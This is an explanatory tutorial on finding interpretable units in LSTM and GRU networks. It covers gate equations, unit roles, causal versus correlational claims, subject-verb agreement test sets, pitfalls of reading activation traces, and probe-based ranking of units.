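# Finding units with specific roles in LSTM and GRU networks

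## How gated recurrent networks work and what a unit's role means

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time. At each step it passes a vector of numbers to the next, and this vector holds everything the network retains from earlier items. The two common kinds are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit network (GRU), a simpler design from 2014. Both were widely used for translation, speech recognition and text prediction before transformers replaced them in most language work.

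Researchers have found that some of the numbers in the vector of an LSTM or GRU behave in ways a person can name. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One number in an LSTM started high on each new line and fell slightly with every character. Another switched on inside quotation marks. The first could be described as counting characters and the second as storing whether the text is inside a quotation, but such descriptions can mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

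### The loop and the gates

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a recurrent network as a function that takes the current item and the previous state and returns the new state. The network applies this function at every step with the same weights, and the state usually starts at zero. A unit (many papers say "neuron" or "cell") is one coordinate of the state.

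In the simplest design, each unit's new value is a weighted sum of the current input and all the old values, which the tanh function squashes into the range from −1 to 1. To hold one value for twenty steps, the network has to recompute it twenty times, and the other terms in the sum can change it each time. Gates remove this difficulty. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies some other quantity, and each unit computes its own gates at each step.

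The equations below describe one LSTM unit. Lowercase letters stand for the unit's own values and weights, X_t is the whole input vector, H_(t−1) contains the previous hidden states of all units in the layer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

```
f_t = σ(w_f·X_t + u_f·H_(t−1) + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(w_i·X_t + u_i·H_(t−1) + b_i)        input gate
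o_t = σ(w_o·X_t + u_o·H_(t−1) + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(w_g·X_t + u_g·H_(t−1) + b_g)     candidate
c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t                 cell state
h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)                         hidden state
```

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate enters, and the output gate sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. The cell state c stays inside the unit, and only the hidden state h reaches the other units, the layer above and the output. An LSTM unit can therefore hold a value for many time steps with its output gate shut, and someone who records only h will see a flat line near zero. Every gate receives all of H_(t−1), so any unit in the layer can open or close the gates of any other.

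Small differences in the forget gate greatly change how long a value lasts. If nothing new enters the cell, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 82% of the cell state after 20 steps (0.99^20), while a gate of 0.9 leaves 12%. Both gates look "open" on a plot. Karpathy and colleagues classed any gate above 0.9 as saturated, and described cells whose forget gates were almost always saturated as nearly perfect integrators. That label can mislead, because a cell with a gate of 0.91 loses 85% of a value in 20 steps. Their quotation cell kept its signal for about 230 characters. A forget gate would have to average about 0.997 to keep half of a value that long without rewriting it.

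The GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced, has no separate cell state and only two gates:

```
z_t = σ(w_z·X_t + u_z·H_(t−1) + b_z)                update gate
r_t = σ(w_r·X_t + u_r·H_(t−1) + b_r)                reset gate
n_t = tanh(w_n·X_t + u_n·(R_t ⊙ H_(t−1)) + b_n)     candidate
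h_t = z_t·h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t)·n_t                   hidden state
```

R_t is the vector of all the units' reset gates, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The update gate mixes the old value and the candidate in shares that add up to one, so a GRU unit, unlike an LSTM unit, cannot keep all of its old value and also add something new. The mixture also keeps h between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's cell state can grow beyond that range. Stored values decay as they do in an LSTM, so with a candidate of zero and a z of 0.99, a unit keeps 82% of its value after 20 steps. A GRU has no output gate, so the output layer and every other unit's gates receive a unit's full value at every step.

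Published GRU equations define z in two opposite ways. Cho and Weiss and their colleagues multiply the old value by z, as above. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, multiply the candidate by z instead, as does Karpathy's group. A z of 0.95 therefore means that a unit keeps nearly all of its old value in the first version and replaces nearly all of it in the second. From here on, z means the share of the old value that is kept, and figures from papers that use the opposite convention appear as 1 − z.

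GRU implementations differ in where they apply the reset gate, and this changes how one unit influences another. In the equations above, a unit's reset gate scales that unit's value as it enters the candidates of the whole layer. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, the documentation for *GRU* applies the gate to the sum that arrives at the unit's own candidate. If unit 12's reset gate is near zero, the other candidates receive almost nothing from unit 12 in the first form, while in the second form unit 12's candidate receives almost nothing from the other units. Chung and colleagues tried both placements and found that they performed equally well.

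### The two kinds of model

Most of the networks in this literature are language models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next symbol (a character or a word), given the symbols so far. At each step, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state for each possible symbol and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the symbol that came next. For example, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examined a network with two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trained on Wikipedia. Nobody labels the subjects, verbs or quotations in the training text. Yet after "the boy near the cars", a good model gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so something in its state must still record that "boy" is singular after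 the plural "cars".

An encoder-decoder model joins two recurrent networks. The encoder reads an input sequence, and its last hidden state serves as a summary of it. The decoder starts from this summary and produces an output sequence one symbol at a time, with each output becoming the next input. Cho's group built their model for translation and gave the decoder the summary at every step. *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler GRU version in which the decoder receives the summary only as its starting state. Lee, Wu and colleagues appended a word and a position to each input line, and the model learned to write a line with that word at that position, with about 98% accuracy. To do this, the decoder's state has to store the word and the number of steps remaining, and has to keep the word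 out of the output until that position.

### Four roles, by their traces

Lee and colleagues sorted the units of their decoder into four roles according to how the units' values change over time. The same roles work for LSTMs, and each implies a prediction that can be tested against recorded values.

A unit that stores an item should take a different value for each item when the item arrives, then hold that value until the network uses it. In an LSTM, the gates should show a matching pattern. For a unit that stores a singular subject, Lakretz and colleagues predicted an input gate that opens at the subject, then stays shut through the intervening nouns. The forget gate should drop to zero at the subject to clear old content, then stay at one, and the output gate should open just before the verb. A unit whose value follows the most recent noun is not storing the subject, even if its value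 is correct in simple sentences.

A counting unit should change by a steady amount with each step, or with each symbol of the kind it counts. In Lee's decoder, the counting units dropped when the position signal arrived, then climbed at a roughly constant rate. They dropped further for later positions, so longer counts took longer to reach the top.

Gating units act on the gates of other units. Lee's group calls its gating units triggering neurons. Their values changed abruptly one step before the word was due, which let the information held in the storing units reach the output. A unit's trace shows only the timing of such a change, so confirming the role also requires examining the weights from the unit into other units' gates.

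An outputting unit is active at the step when the network outputs a particular symbol, and has large weights to that symbol. In Lee's decoder, such units had values close to −1 or +1 at that step. A unit can have more than one role. Some units stored information until the step before the output and then switched to outputting, so it is safer to assign a role for a range of time steps than permanently.

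### What a claim about a unit can mean

If a unit's value is always positive after a singular subject and negative after a plural one, a researcher could make any of the following claims.

1. The property can be read from the unit. Given the value, one can tell the subject's number.
2. The behaviour needs the unit. Without it, the model picks the wrong verb form.
3. Changing the unit is enough to change the behaviour. Give it the value it has for a plural subject, and the model picks a plural verb.
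4. The unit does this and little else.

The first claim rests on observation, and a probe (a small separate model that predicts a property from recorded values) can establish it. Testing the others requires changing the unit's value, either by ablation (replacing it with an uninformative value) or by overwriting it with a value from another sentence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims into three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals about a single case, and argues that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Even a successful ablation supports a claim only about the sentences tested, and does not show that the unit is *the* mechanism.

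A toy network makes the gap visible. Let two units, A and B, both take the value +1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. The model picks the singular verb when a weighted sum of A and B is positive and the plural verb when it is negative. For a singular subject, everything depends on the output weights:

| Weights on A and B | Sum, intact | Sum with A set to 0 | Sum with A flipped to −1 |
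|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A probe on A is right every time in all three rows. In the first row, A has no path to the verb, so only the first claim holds. In the second row, the model still chooses correctly when A is set to zero, because B is sufficient, so the second claim fails. The third claim holds because flipping A reverses the choice. If ablating a unit has no effect, then, the unit may play no part or it may have a backup. All three claims hold only in the last row, where the correct choice requires A and flipping A reverses it.

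In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define scores for claims of this kind. Necessity is the fraction of performance lost on ablation. This understates the damage for a choice between two verb forms, because a fall from 96% to 50%, which is pure guessing, scores only 0.48. It therefore makes sense to subtract chance first. Specificity is the unit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablation lowers accuracy by 40 points on agreement and 10 on closing quotation marks, specificity is 0.8. Adding controls can only lower this score or leave it unchanged. Their sufficiency score is stricter than the third claim above, which corresponds to what they list separately as an interchange test. Sufficiency measures how much of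 the behaviour remains when everything *except* the chosen units is replaced. A single storing unit will nearly always fail this test, since it cannot read a sentence or produce a verb alone.

All four claims can be true without establishing a unit's role. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance (interfering with a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what operation the part performs). They illustrate the problem with an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing at once because it also upsets circuits downstream, yet the song recovers after a permanent lesion. Similarly, in a recurrent network, removing a unit that stores the subject's number can produce the same wrong verb as removing a unit that opens the store's input gate. Intervening halfway between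 subject and verb distinguishes them. Clearing the store's cell state at that point erases the number, but silencing the gating unit should have no effect, because the number was already stored at the subject. According to Hu and colleagues, an explanation has to specify the operation and predict such differences. It should also describe how the parts depend on one another and which findings hold in other conditions, such as a new training run.

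### One unit or many

Hu and colleagues also advise treating the choice to study single units as a hypothesis. Information may be local, meaning that one unit or a few carry it, or distributed, meaning that it exists only as a pattern across many units. Lakretz's group places sparse coding between the two and distinguishes the three by the fraction of active units that carry the information.

In brain research, the extreme case of local coding is called a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin, about a surgeon who removes the exact cells that encode a patient's mother. Jerzy Konorski had already proposed a similar idea seriously, calling the cells gnostic units. Decades later, recordings from patients revealed a neuron that responded to pictures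 of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, and the team that recorded such cells described the coding as sparse and said they were not grandmother cells. Barwich counts the idea as a failure, but others still defend it. One defence, *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's strict definition of local coding, in which a unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else.

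Lakretz and colleagues used the nickname for two units in their LSTM that carry grammatical number over long distances. Their sense of it is looser, since it covers small sets of cells and requires only that the coding not be distributed. Bowers's definition is stricter because it includes the fourth claim, and many units would not meet it. Barez's survey calls a unit polysemantic when the unit responds strongly to two distinct concepts and affects behaviour connected with both.

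Some findings fall between the two extremes. In Lee's decoder, the units that store a given word make up 15% to 25% of the layer, which is a "small group" only relative to the whole layer. At the distributed extreme, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations (2024)* describes GRUs that store a whole list of symbols in one shared space. Each symbol has a fixed direction across many units, and its magnitude encodes its position in the list. The network sets this magnitude by gradually closing its gates together as it reads the list. No single unit stores the symbol at a given position, and clearing any one unit would remove a little of every symbol whose direction includes it.

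## Choosing a test behaviour and reading activation traces

A search for units starts with choosing a behaviour that the model performs well. If the model is only guessing, there is no mechanism to find, and ablating units can't reduce its performance. The test sequences should come in sets that differ in a single property, so that any difference between their traces can be attributed to that property. Candidate units should then be tested on new sequences, because in a large network some units will fit the behaviour by chance. With 1,300 units, a test with a 1% false-positive rate passes about 13 unrelated ones.

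### Number agreement as the model case

An English present-tense verb matches its subject in number, however many words separate them. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned agreement into a test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. The network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural.

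Their results show why average accuracy is a poor guide. A 50-unit LSTM trained directly on this task made errors on only 0.83% of verbs in Wikipedia text, but a baseline network that received only the common nouns, in order, made errors on just 4.2%. Most sentences are easy, often because the verb comes right after its subject. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to about 6% and the baseline's to 46%. Only sentences with attractors would reveal that a unit merely follows the latest noun.

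Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which had no direct training on agreement and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got much better results from larger and more carefully tuned LSTMs, with 81% accuracy in English (on only 41 sentences) and 92% in Italian. They also checked whether the models relied on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. So they replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense such as "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Accuracy fell to 74% in English and 86% in Italian, still far above the 43% and 53% that a model based on counts of five-word sequences achieved. Lakretz and colleagues later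 found their number units in one of these LSTMs.

Hard sentences are rare in natural text, and they differ from one another in many ways at once. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. When another noun comes between the subject and the verb, the set includes all four combinations of singular and plural. The combinations in which both nouns have the same number are needed too. A model that always prefers the singular verb because it is more common scores 100% on the two combinations with a singular subject and 0% on the two with a plural subject.

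Lakretz and colleagues built their own templates for the study of single units. They drew words from small pools (20 nouns, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions) and made 600 sentences for each condition. The intact model's accuracy on three of their tasks was:

| Task | Example with a singular subject | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 100% | 100% |
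| Adverb | the boy probably greets the guy | 100% | 99.6% |
| Prepositional phrase, matching noun | the boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Prepositional phrase, attractor | the boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | 92.0% |

Each row adds one difficulty to the row above: distance, then a second noun, then a conflict between the nouns. Even in the hardest row, accuracy is far enough above the 50% expected from guessing for damage to a unit to cause a noticeable drop. The margin is too small when a name replaces the second noun ("the boys near Pat greet"), where accuracy for plural subjects was 68.9%, less than 19 points above guessing.

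To score a sentence, one gives the model "the boy near the cars" and compares the probabilities of "greets" and "greet" as the next word. The model is correct if "greets" is more probable. This yes-or-no score is the same for probabilities of 0.030 and 0.029 as for 0.030 and 0.001, so it is worth also saving the logarithm of their ratio, which is 0.03 in the first case and 3.4 in the second. A unit can change this log ratio without changing which verb is more probable.

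The result also depends on which verbs are in the test. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, ran existing templates through four transformers, with roughly a thousand verbs instead of the usual handful. For verbs in a subordinate clause ("the bankers knew the officer smiles"), the accuracy of one version of BERT, a widely used transformer, dropped from 89% to 67%. They propose two scores. The first gives every verb equal weight and measures whether the model can conjugate any verb. The second is the share of probability that falls on correct forms, and it measures what the model is likely to write. The same model scored 92% on the second, so its errors were mostly on verbs it would rarely choose.

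If a researcher splits template sentences at random, all 20 nouns and 15 verbs appear in both halves, so a unit that responds to a few particular words passes the confirmation test. It is safer to reserve some nouns and verbs, and ideally a whole sentence type, for confirmation. For models of other languages, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has 128,321 ready-made pairs in 101 languages, 90 of which have pairs for subject-verb number agreement.

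### Recording and averaging

A complete LSTM recording has six values for each unit at each step: the three gates, the candidate, c and h. A GRU recording has four: z, r, the candidate and h. If storage is short, c and h are the ones to keep. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, a paper on a visualisation tool, found cell states easier to work with. PyTorch's LSTM layer returns the top layer's h at every step but c only at the end of the sequence, so recording c requires feeding in one word at a time. The layer doesn't return the gates, so they have to be recomputed from the weights.

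The traces then need to be aligned. The network predicts each word from its state after the previous one, so its choice of verb depends on the state at the word before the verb. In "the boy near the cars greets", that word is the attractor, so the network has to process "cars" and choose the verb in the same step. Lakretz and colleagues also used a version with an adverb after the attractor ("the boy near the car kindly greets the guy"), which separates the two events. In natural text, where the distance between subject and verb varies, traces need aligning twice, once at the subject and once at the word before the verb. Averaging unaligned traces can make a unit appear to have a role it doesn't have. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, but at a different step in each of ten sequences, its average climbs by 0.1 per step and looks exactly like a counter.

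Averaging by condition then shows which property the unit follows. For the prepositional-phrase sentences, there are four averages at each step, one for each combination of subject and second noun. The table gives invented values for two units at the word before the verb:

| | Both singular | Singular subject, plural noun | Plural subject, singular noun | Both plural | Effect of subject | Effect of second noun |
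|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Unit B | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

The effect of the subject is the mean of the two singular-subject columns minus the mean of the two plural-subject columns, and the effect of the second noun is calculated the same way. Unit A is a candidate for storing the subject's number. Unit B follows the latest noun, although it separates singular from plural more widely than Unit A does in the two matching conditions alone. The plot should also show the spread within each condition, because an average of zero can come from a unit that stays near zero or from one that is strongly positive in half the sentences and strongly negative in the rest.

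Linzen and colleagues used this method on their 50-unit network, with 80 sentence openings of the forms "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". After "of", the coming verb agrees with "toys", while after "that" it agrees with "boy". Averages over ten sentences per condition revealed a unit that tracked the grammatical number of "toys" through the "of" phrase, reset at "that", and then tracked the number of "boy". Other units held the number of the main subject throughout, or followed that of the latest noun. Traces from short sentences don't show whether a unit keeps its role in longer ones. In "the houses that the man from the office across the street", the resetting unit's value drifted back as the phrase grew, and the network predicted the wrong verb form.

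Once templates have produced a candidate unit, the researcher should score it on new, ordinary text. Counting how many of the inputs with the highest activations have the property is a bad way to do this. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 characters are inside quotation marks, and a unit is active on 100 of those 2,000 and nowhere else. All of its top examples fit the label "inside a quotation", but the unit misses 95% of quoted text. Its intersection over union, the number of characters that are both quoted and active divided by the number that are quoted, active or both, is only 0.05.

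*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 such scores with two checks. The first deletes half of a unit's correct labels at random, and the second adds as many random wrong ones. A useful score should drop in both checks. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The share of top examples that fit the label never dropped in the second check. The more familiar AUC (the chance that a random input with the property has a higher activation than a random input without it) and the difference between two averages also failed, mostly on properties that are rare in the data, so both are reasonable for balanced template sentences but risky for running text. On units whose function was known in advance, correlation over all inputs did best.

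### The first readable cells

Karpathy and colleagues took few of these precautions, but their paper is still the natural starting point because it showed that networks trained on real text contain readable cells. They coloured each character by the value of tanh(c) for one cell and looked for patterns. Besides the line-length and quotation cells, they found cells that switched on inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and cells that activated more strongly as code became more deeply indented.

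The quotation cell tracked a span of about 230 characters, although the error signal travelled back through only 100 characters during training, so the network could not learn directly from a dependency that long. The paper's explanation is that such cells form on shorter quotations and then generalise. This is plausible, because a cell that switches on at one quotation mark and off at the next can work the same way whatever the distance between them, but the paper did not test it, for example by training only on short quotations.

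They also measured the share of time steps at which each gate's value was below 0.1 (saturated shut) or above 0.9 (saturated open). Gates in the upper layers of their LSTMs were often saturated. First-layer gates mostly stayed in between in every model they trained, and they could not explain why. No cell had a forget gate that was nearly always shut, which would have erased its stored value at almost every step. No output gate was always open or always shut, so each cell's contents reached the rest of the network at some times and were blocked at others.

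In the first layer of Karpathy and colleagues' GRU, z and the reset gates were hardly ever above 0.9. They took this to mean that the layer barely used its previous state. The counts alone don't establish this, because a unit with a steady z of 0.8 never counts as saturated but still keeps about a third of its old value after five steps. Saturation counts are useful for making a shortlist of units that could hold information for a long time, but they don't show what that information is.

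### Matching a span of text to units

Scanning coloured text for hundreds of cells is slow, and LSTMVis automates part of it. The user selects a span of text that might share a property with other spans, such as being a noun phrase, and sets a threshold. The tool selects all units whose values stay at or above the threshold throughout the span. The user can also require that the units be below it just before or just after the span, which removes units that are always on. LSTMVis then searches the dataset for other spans where the same units are on, ranks them by how many of the selected units they share, and displays the top 50. If the matches have the hypothesised property, they support the hypothesis.

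Strobelt and colleagues tested the tool on an artificial language where the right answer was known. The language consists of nested brackets, at most four deep, and digits that always equal the current depth. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol, then selected an opening bracket followed by a 4. Several units were on for this span, and the tool's matches were stretches of varying length at depth four. Units that respond to the digit 4 could have produced most of these matches, because every 4 is at depth four. But the selected units were also on in an empty pair of brackets, which contains no digit, and this suggests that they track depth rather than the digit.

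The threshold biases the search because a unit counts as "on" only when its value is high. The number units that Lakretz and colleagues found signal their preferred number with strongly negative values, so this search would miss them unless the user also ran it with the signs reversed. Strobelt and colleagues say that a good set of matches is only a lead. When noun phrases in a newspaper corpus matched other noun phrases, they went outside the tool to compare the on-off patterns of all the labelled phrases. These patterns, which involved many units, separated noun phrases from verb phrases. In text and biological data, they rarely found single units with a clear meaning, except those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were much easier to interpret in a model of pop-song chords, where one stayed on from the start of a standard progression until its resolution.

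### How a convincing trace misleads

The most direct warning about relying on top examples comes from a study of a transformer. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by the activation of single units in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were all about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they showed people taking out or handling objects. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have given the unit a clear and confident label.

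To find out how common this is, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 single units, but in only 14% of 29 random sets. They repeated the test with 33 random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all the units, and the annotators found patterns in 82%. The samples are small, but there is no sign that single units were more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

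Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction stands for. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each one. Some patterns were real, though, since the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation in all four datasets. The percentages apply to BERT and can't be assumed to hold for an LSTM, but the same control can be used on both. Before naming a unit, one can mix its top examples with those of a few random directions and see whether a reader can tell them apart.

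Later work has tried several remedies. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its top examples from varied corpora and checks that each set comes from at least two. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns each concept a range of activation values instead of giving each unit one label, which suits a recurrent unit whose middle values mean something different from its extremes. *From Input to Output* (2026) inserts many different words into fixed short templates. In one case, this revealed responses to place expressions in several languages that were missing from the corpus examples.

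More text alone does not solve the problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features with few active at a time. One language model described each feature from examples, and another scored the description. On three of the four scores, the ten best features from one random draw of examples had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another draw of the same corpus. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so they did not reveal the problem. A claim about a particular unit therefore needs, at minimum, a check that the label stays the same when the examples are redrawn a few times. Even that is not enough, because a reproducible description can still fail to match the unit's role, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

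Balanced test data addresses a different problem, that a unit may track something correlated with the property of interest instead of the property itself. Lakretz and colleagues wanted units that track syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. Depth tends to grow as a sentence goes on, so a unit that only counted words would appear to track it. To separate the two, the researchers generated 300 sentences for every length from 2 to 25 words, then picked words so that every combination of position (7 to 12) and depth (3 to 8) occurred about equally often. Karpathy and colleagues did not test their line-length cell this way. Its value falls with each character, but in a book with lines of about 70 characters, the number of characters since the last line break correlates with the number of words. Lines made only of very long or very short words would distinguish a cell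 that counts characters from one that counts words.

Hand-picked examples can also exaggerate how reliably a cell remembers. The quotation cell stayed on throughout the long passage shown. But when Karpathy and colleagues measured how well the LSTM predicted closing braces in computer code, its advantage over a model that saw only the last 20 characters peaked when the opening brace was about 60 characters back, and shrank at longer distances.

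None of these checks can show that the network uses the cell. Karpathy and colleagues found that their LSTM was much better than the 20-character model at predicting line breaks, so something in the network must track the distance from the last one. The line-length cell is an obvious candidate, but other cells could be doing the same job, and they did not change the cell's value to see whether the predicted line break moved.

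## Ranking candidate units with probes

Reading traces works when a researcher already suspects a few units or has time to look at all of them. With 1,300 units, it is quicker to train a probe to predict the property from all units at once, then work out which units the prediction depends on. The order of the resulting shortlist depends heavily on the method, and two reasonable methods can pick mostly different units from the same recordings.

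### From all units to a few

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For number agreement, each training example is the network's state at one step of one sentence, labelled singular or plural. The probe multiplies each unit's value x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Training looks for the weights with the lowest loss:

```
p(plural) = σ(w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_D·x_D + b)
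loss = −Σ log(probability of the correct label) + λ1·Σ|w_j| + λ2·Σ w_j²
```

The last two terms penalise large weights. The λ1 term is the L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the λ2 term is the L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights but rarely sets any to zero. If the property is a quantity, such as sentence length or syntactic depth, a linear regression replaces the logistic one. The probe's score has to come from examples outside the training set, because when there are fewer training examples than units, a linear probe can almost always separate any two groups of them, even groups drawn at random.

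The simplest way to narrow the list of candidates is to test each unit alone, either by finding the best threshold on its value or by comparing its averages for the two labels. This misses units that are informative only in combination. Suppose unit X holds the subject's number plus the position in the sentence, and unit Y holds only the position. X alone predicts number poorly and Y alone doesn't predict it at all, but X minus Y predicts it perfectly. A probe on all units finds the pair, but it gives Y a large weight even though Y contains nothing about number. A large weight therefore doesn't prove that a unit carries the property.

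Sparse probes use the L1 penalty and keep only the units with nonzero weights, but they handle correlated units poorly. Suppose two units are near-copies and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L2 penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for an even split and 2² = 4 if one unit gets all the weight, so the copies share it. Ten copies would get 0.2 each, and a less informative unit with a weight of 0.5 would outrank them all. With two copies, the L1 penalty is 2 either way, so the probe tends to keep whichever copy fits the sample slightly better and drop the other.

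Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined the L1 and L2 penalties, a method called elastic net, to find both isolated units and correlated groups. They applied it to LSTM translation and language models and ranked units by the absolute value of their weights. The salient units were the highest-ranked ones that together made up a chosen share of the total. The penalties need tuning, because too strong a penalty can make the probe so inaccurate that its weights would mean little. For English parts of speech, the probe was 94.0% accurate without penalties and 93.4% at the setting they chose, but an L1 penalty a thousand times stronger cut accuracy to below 48%.

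Recursive elimination starts with all units, removes the one with the smallest weight, refits the probe and repeats. When one of two duplicate units is removed, the other takes over its weight at the next fit, so the method is less likely to lose a whole group of duplicates. But the final list may include only one unit from the group, without showing that it has backups. Lee and colleagues used this method with a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, to find candidate units in their GRU decoder. They kept the selection loose because later tests would remove false positives. They also required the probe on all units to exceed 95% accuracy before they looked for individual units. A threshold like this needs balanced labels, because with 50 equally common words, a probe that always predicts "not this word" is 98% accurate.

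Scale distorts all of these rankings. If one unit ranges from −0.9 to 0.9 and an equally informative one from −0.09 to 0.09, the second needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the probe's output. An unpenalised probe therefore ranks the second unit higher, a penalised one tends to drop it, and a comparison of averages ranks it far lower. The problem is worse for an LSTM's cell states, which have no fixed range. The standard remedy is to subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training examples only. This makes the probe's weights comparable across units, but it also raises the rank of units whose values barely vary, and those may have little effect on the rest of the network.

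Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, measured how much the choice of method affects which units are selected. They standardised 9,216 coordinates from BERT's 12 layers and looked for those that distinguish human text from text by each of six language models. An L1 probe selected 58 to 85 coordinates per language model on average, and a ranking by single-unit AUC selected 38 to 784. The overlap between the two selections (intersection over union) was only 0.05 to 0.19.

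The same measure can show whether a ranking is stable. Blicharz and Grunwald fitted each L1 probe 15 times on different subsets of 7,500 texts, and kept the coordinates that appeared in at least 12 fits. The average overlap between two fits was 0.67 to 0.76. In a trial with 1,000 texts, it was 0.50 or lower for every language model, so a ranking from one fit on a small dataset depends largely on which texts the dataset contains.

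### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, and a strong one can learn the property from its training labels even if the network never computed it. To check for this in part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

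They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions. All figures are percentages, or percentage points for selectivity:

| Probe on ELMo's first LSTM layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorised far more. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one learned 71% of the random tags. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 points), possibly because the first layer makes it easier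 to identify the word.

Template sentences are especially easy for a probe to memorise because they use few nouns. Twenty nouns, for example, have only 40 singular and plural forms. If the state before the verb still reflects which noun was the subject, a linear probe on 650 units can probably learn any labelling of those forms, including a random one. The control task then only confirms that the probe can memorise, and reserving some nouns for testing is again the better protection.

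*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label in every context, even a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the best model for a control task therefore only memorises each word's label, and that the task is nothing like language.

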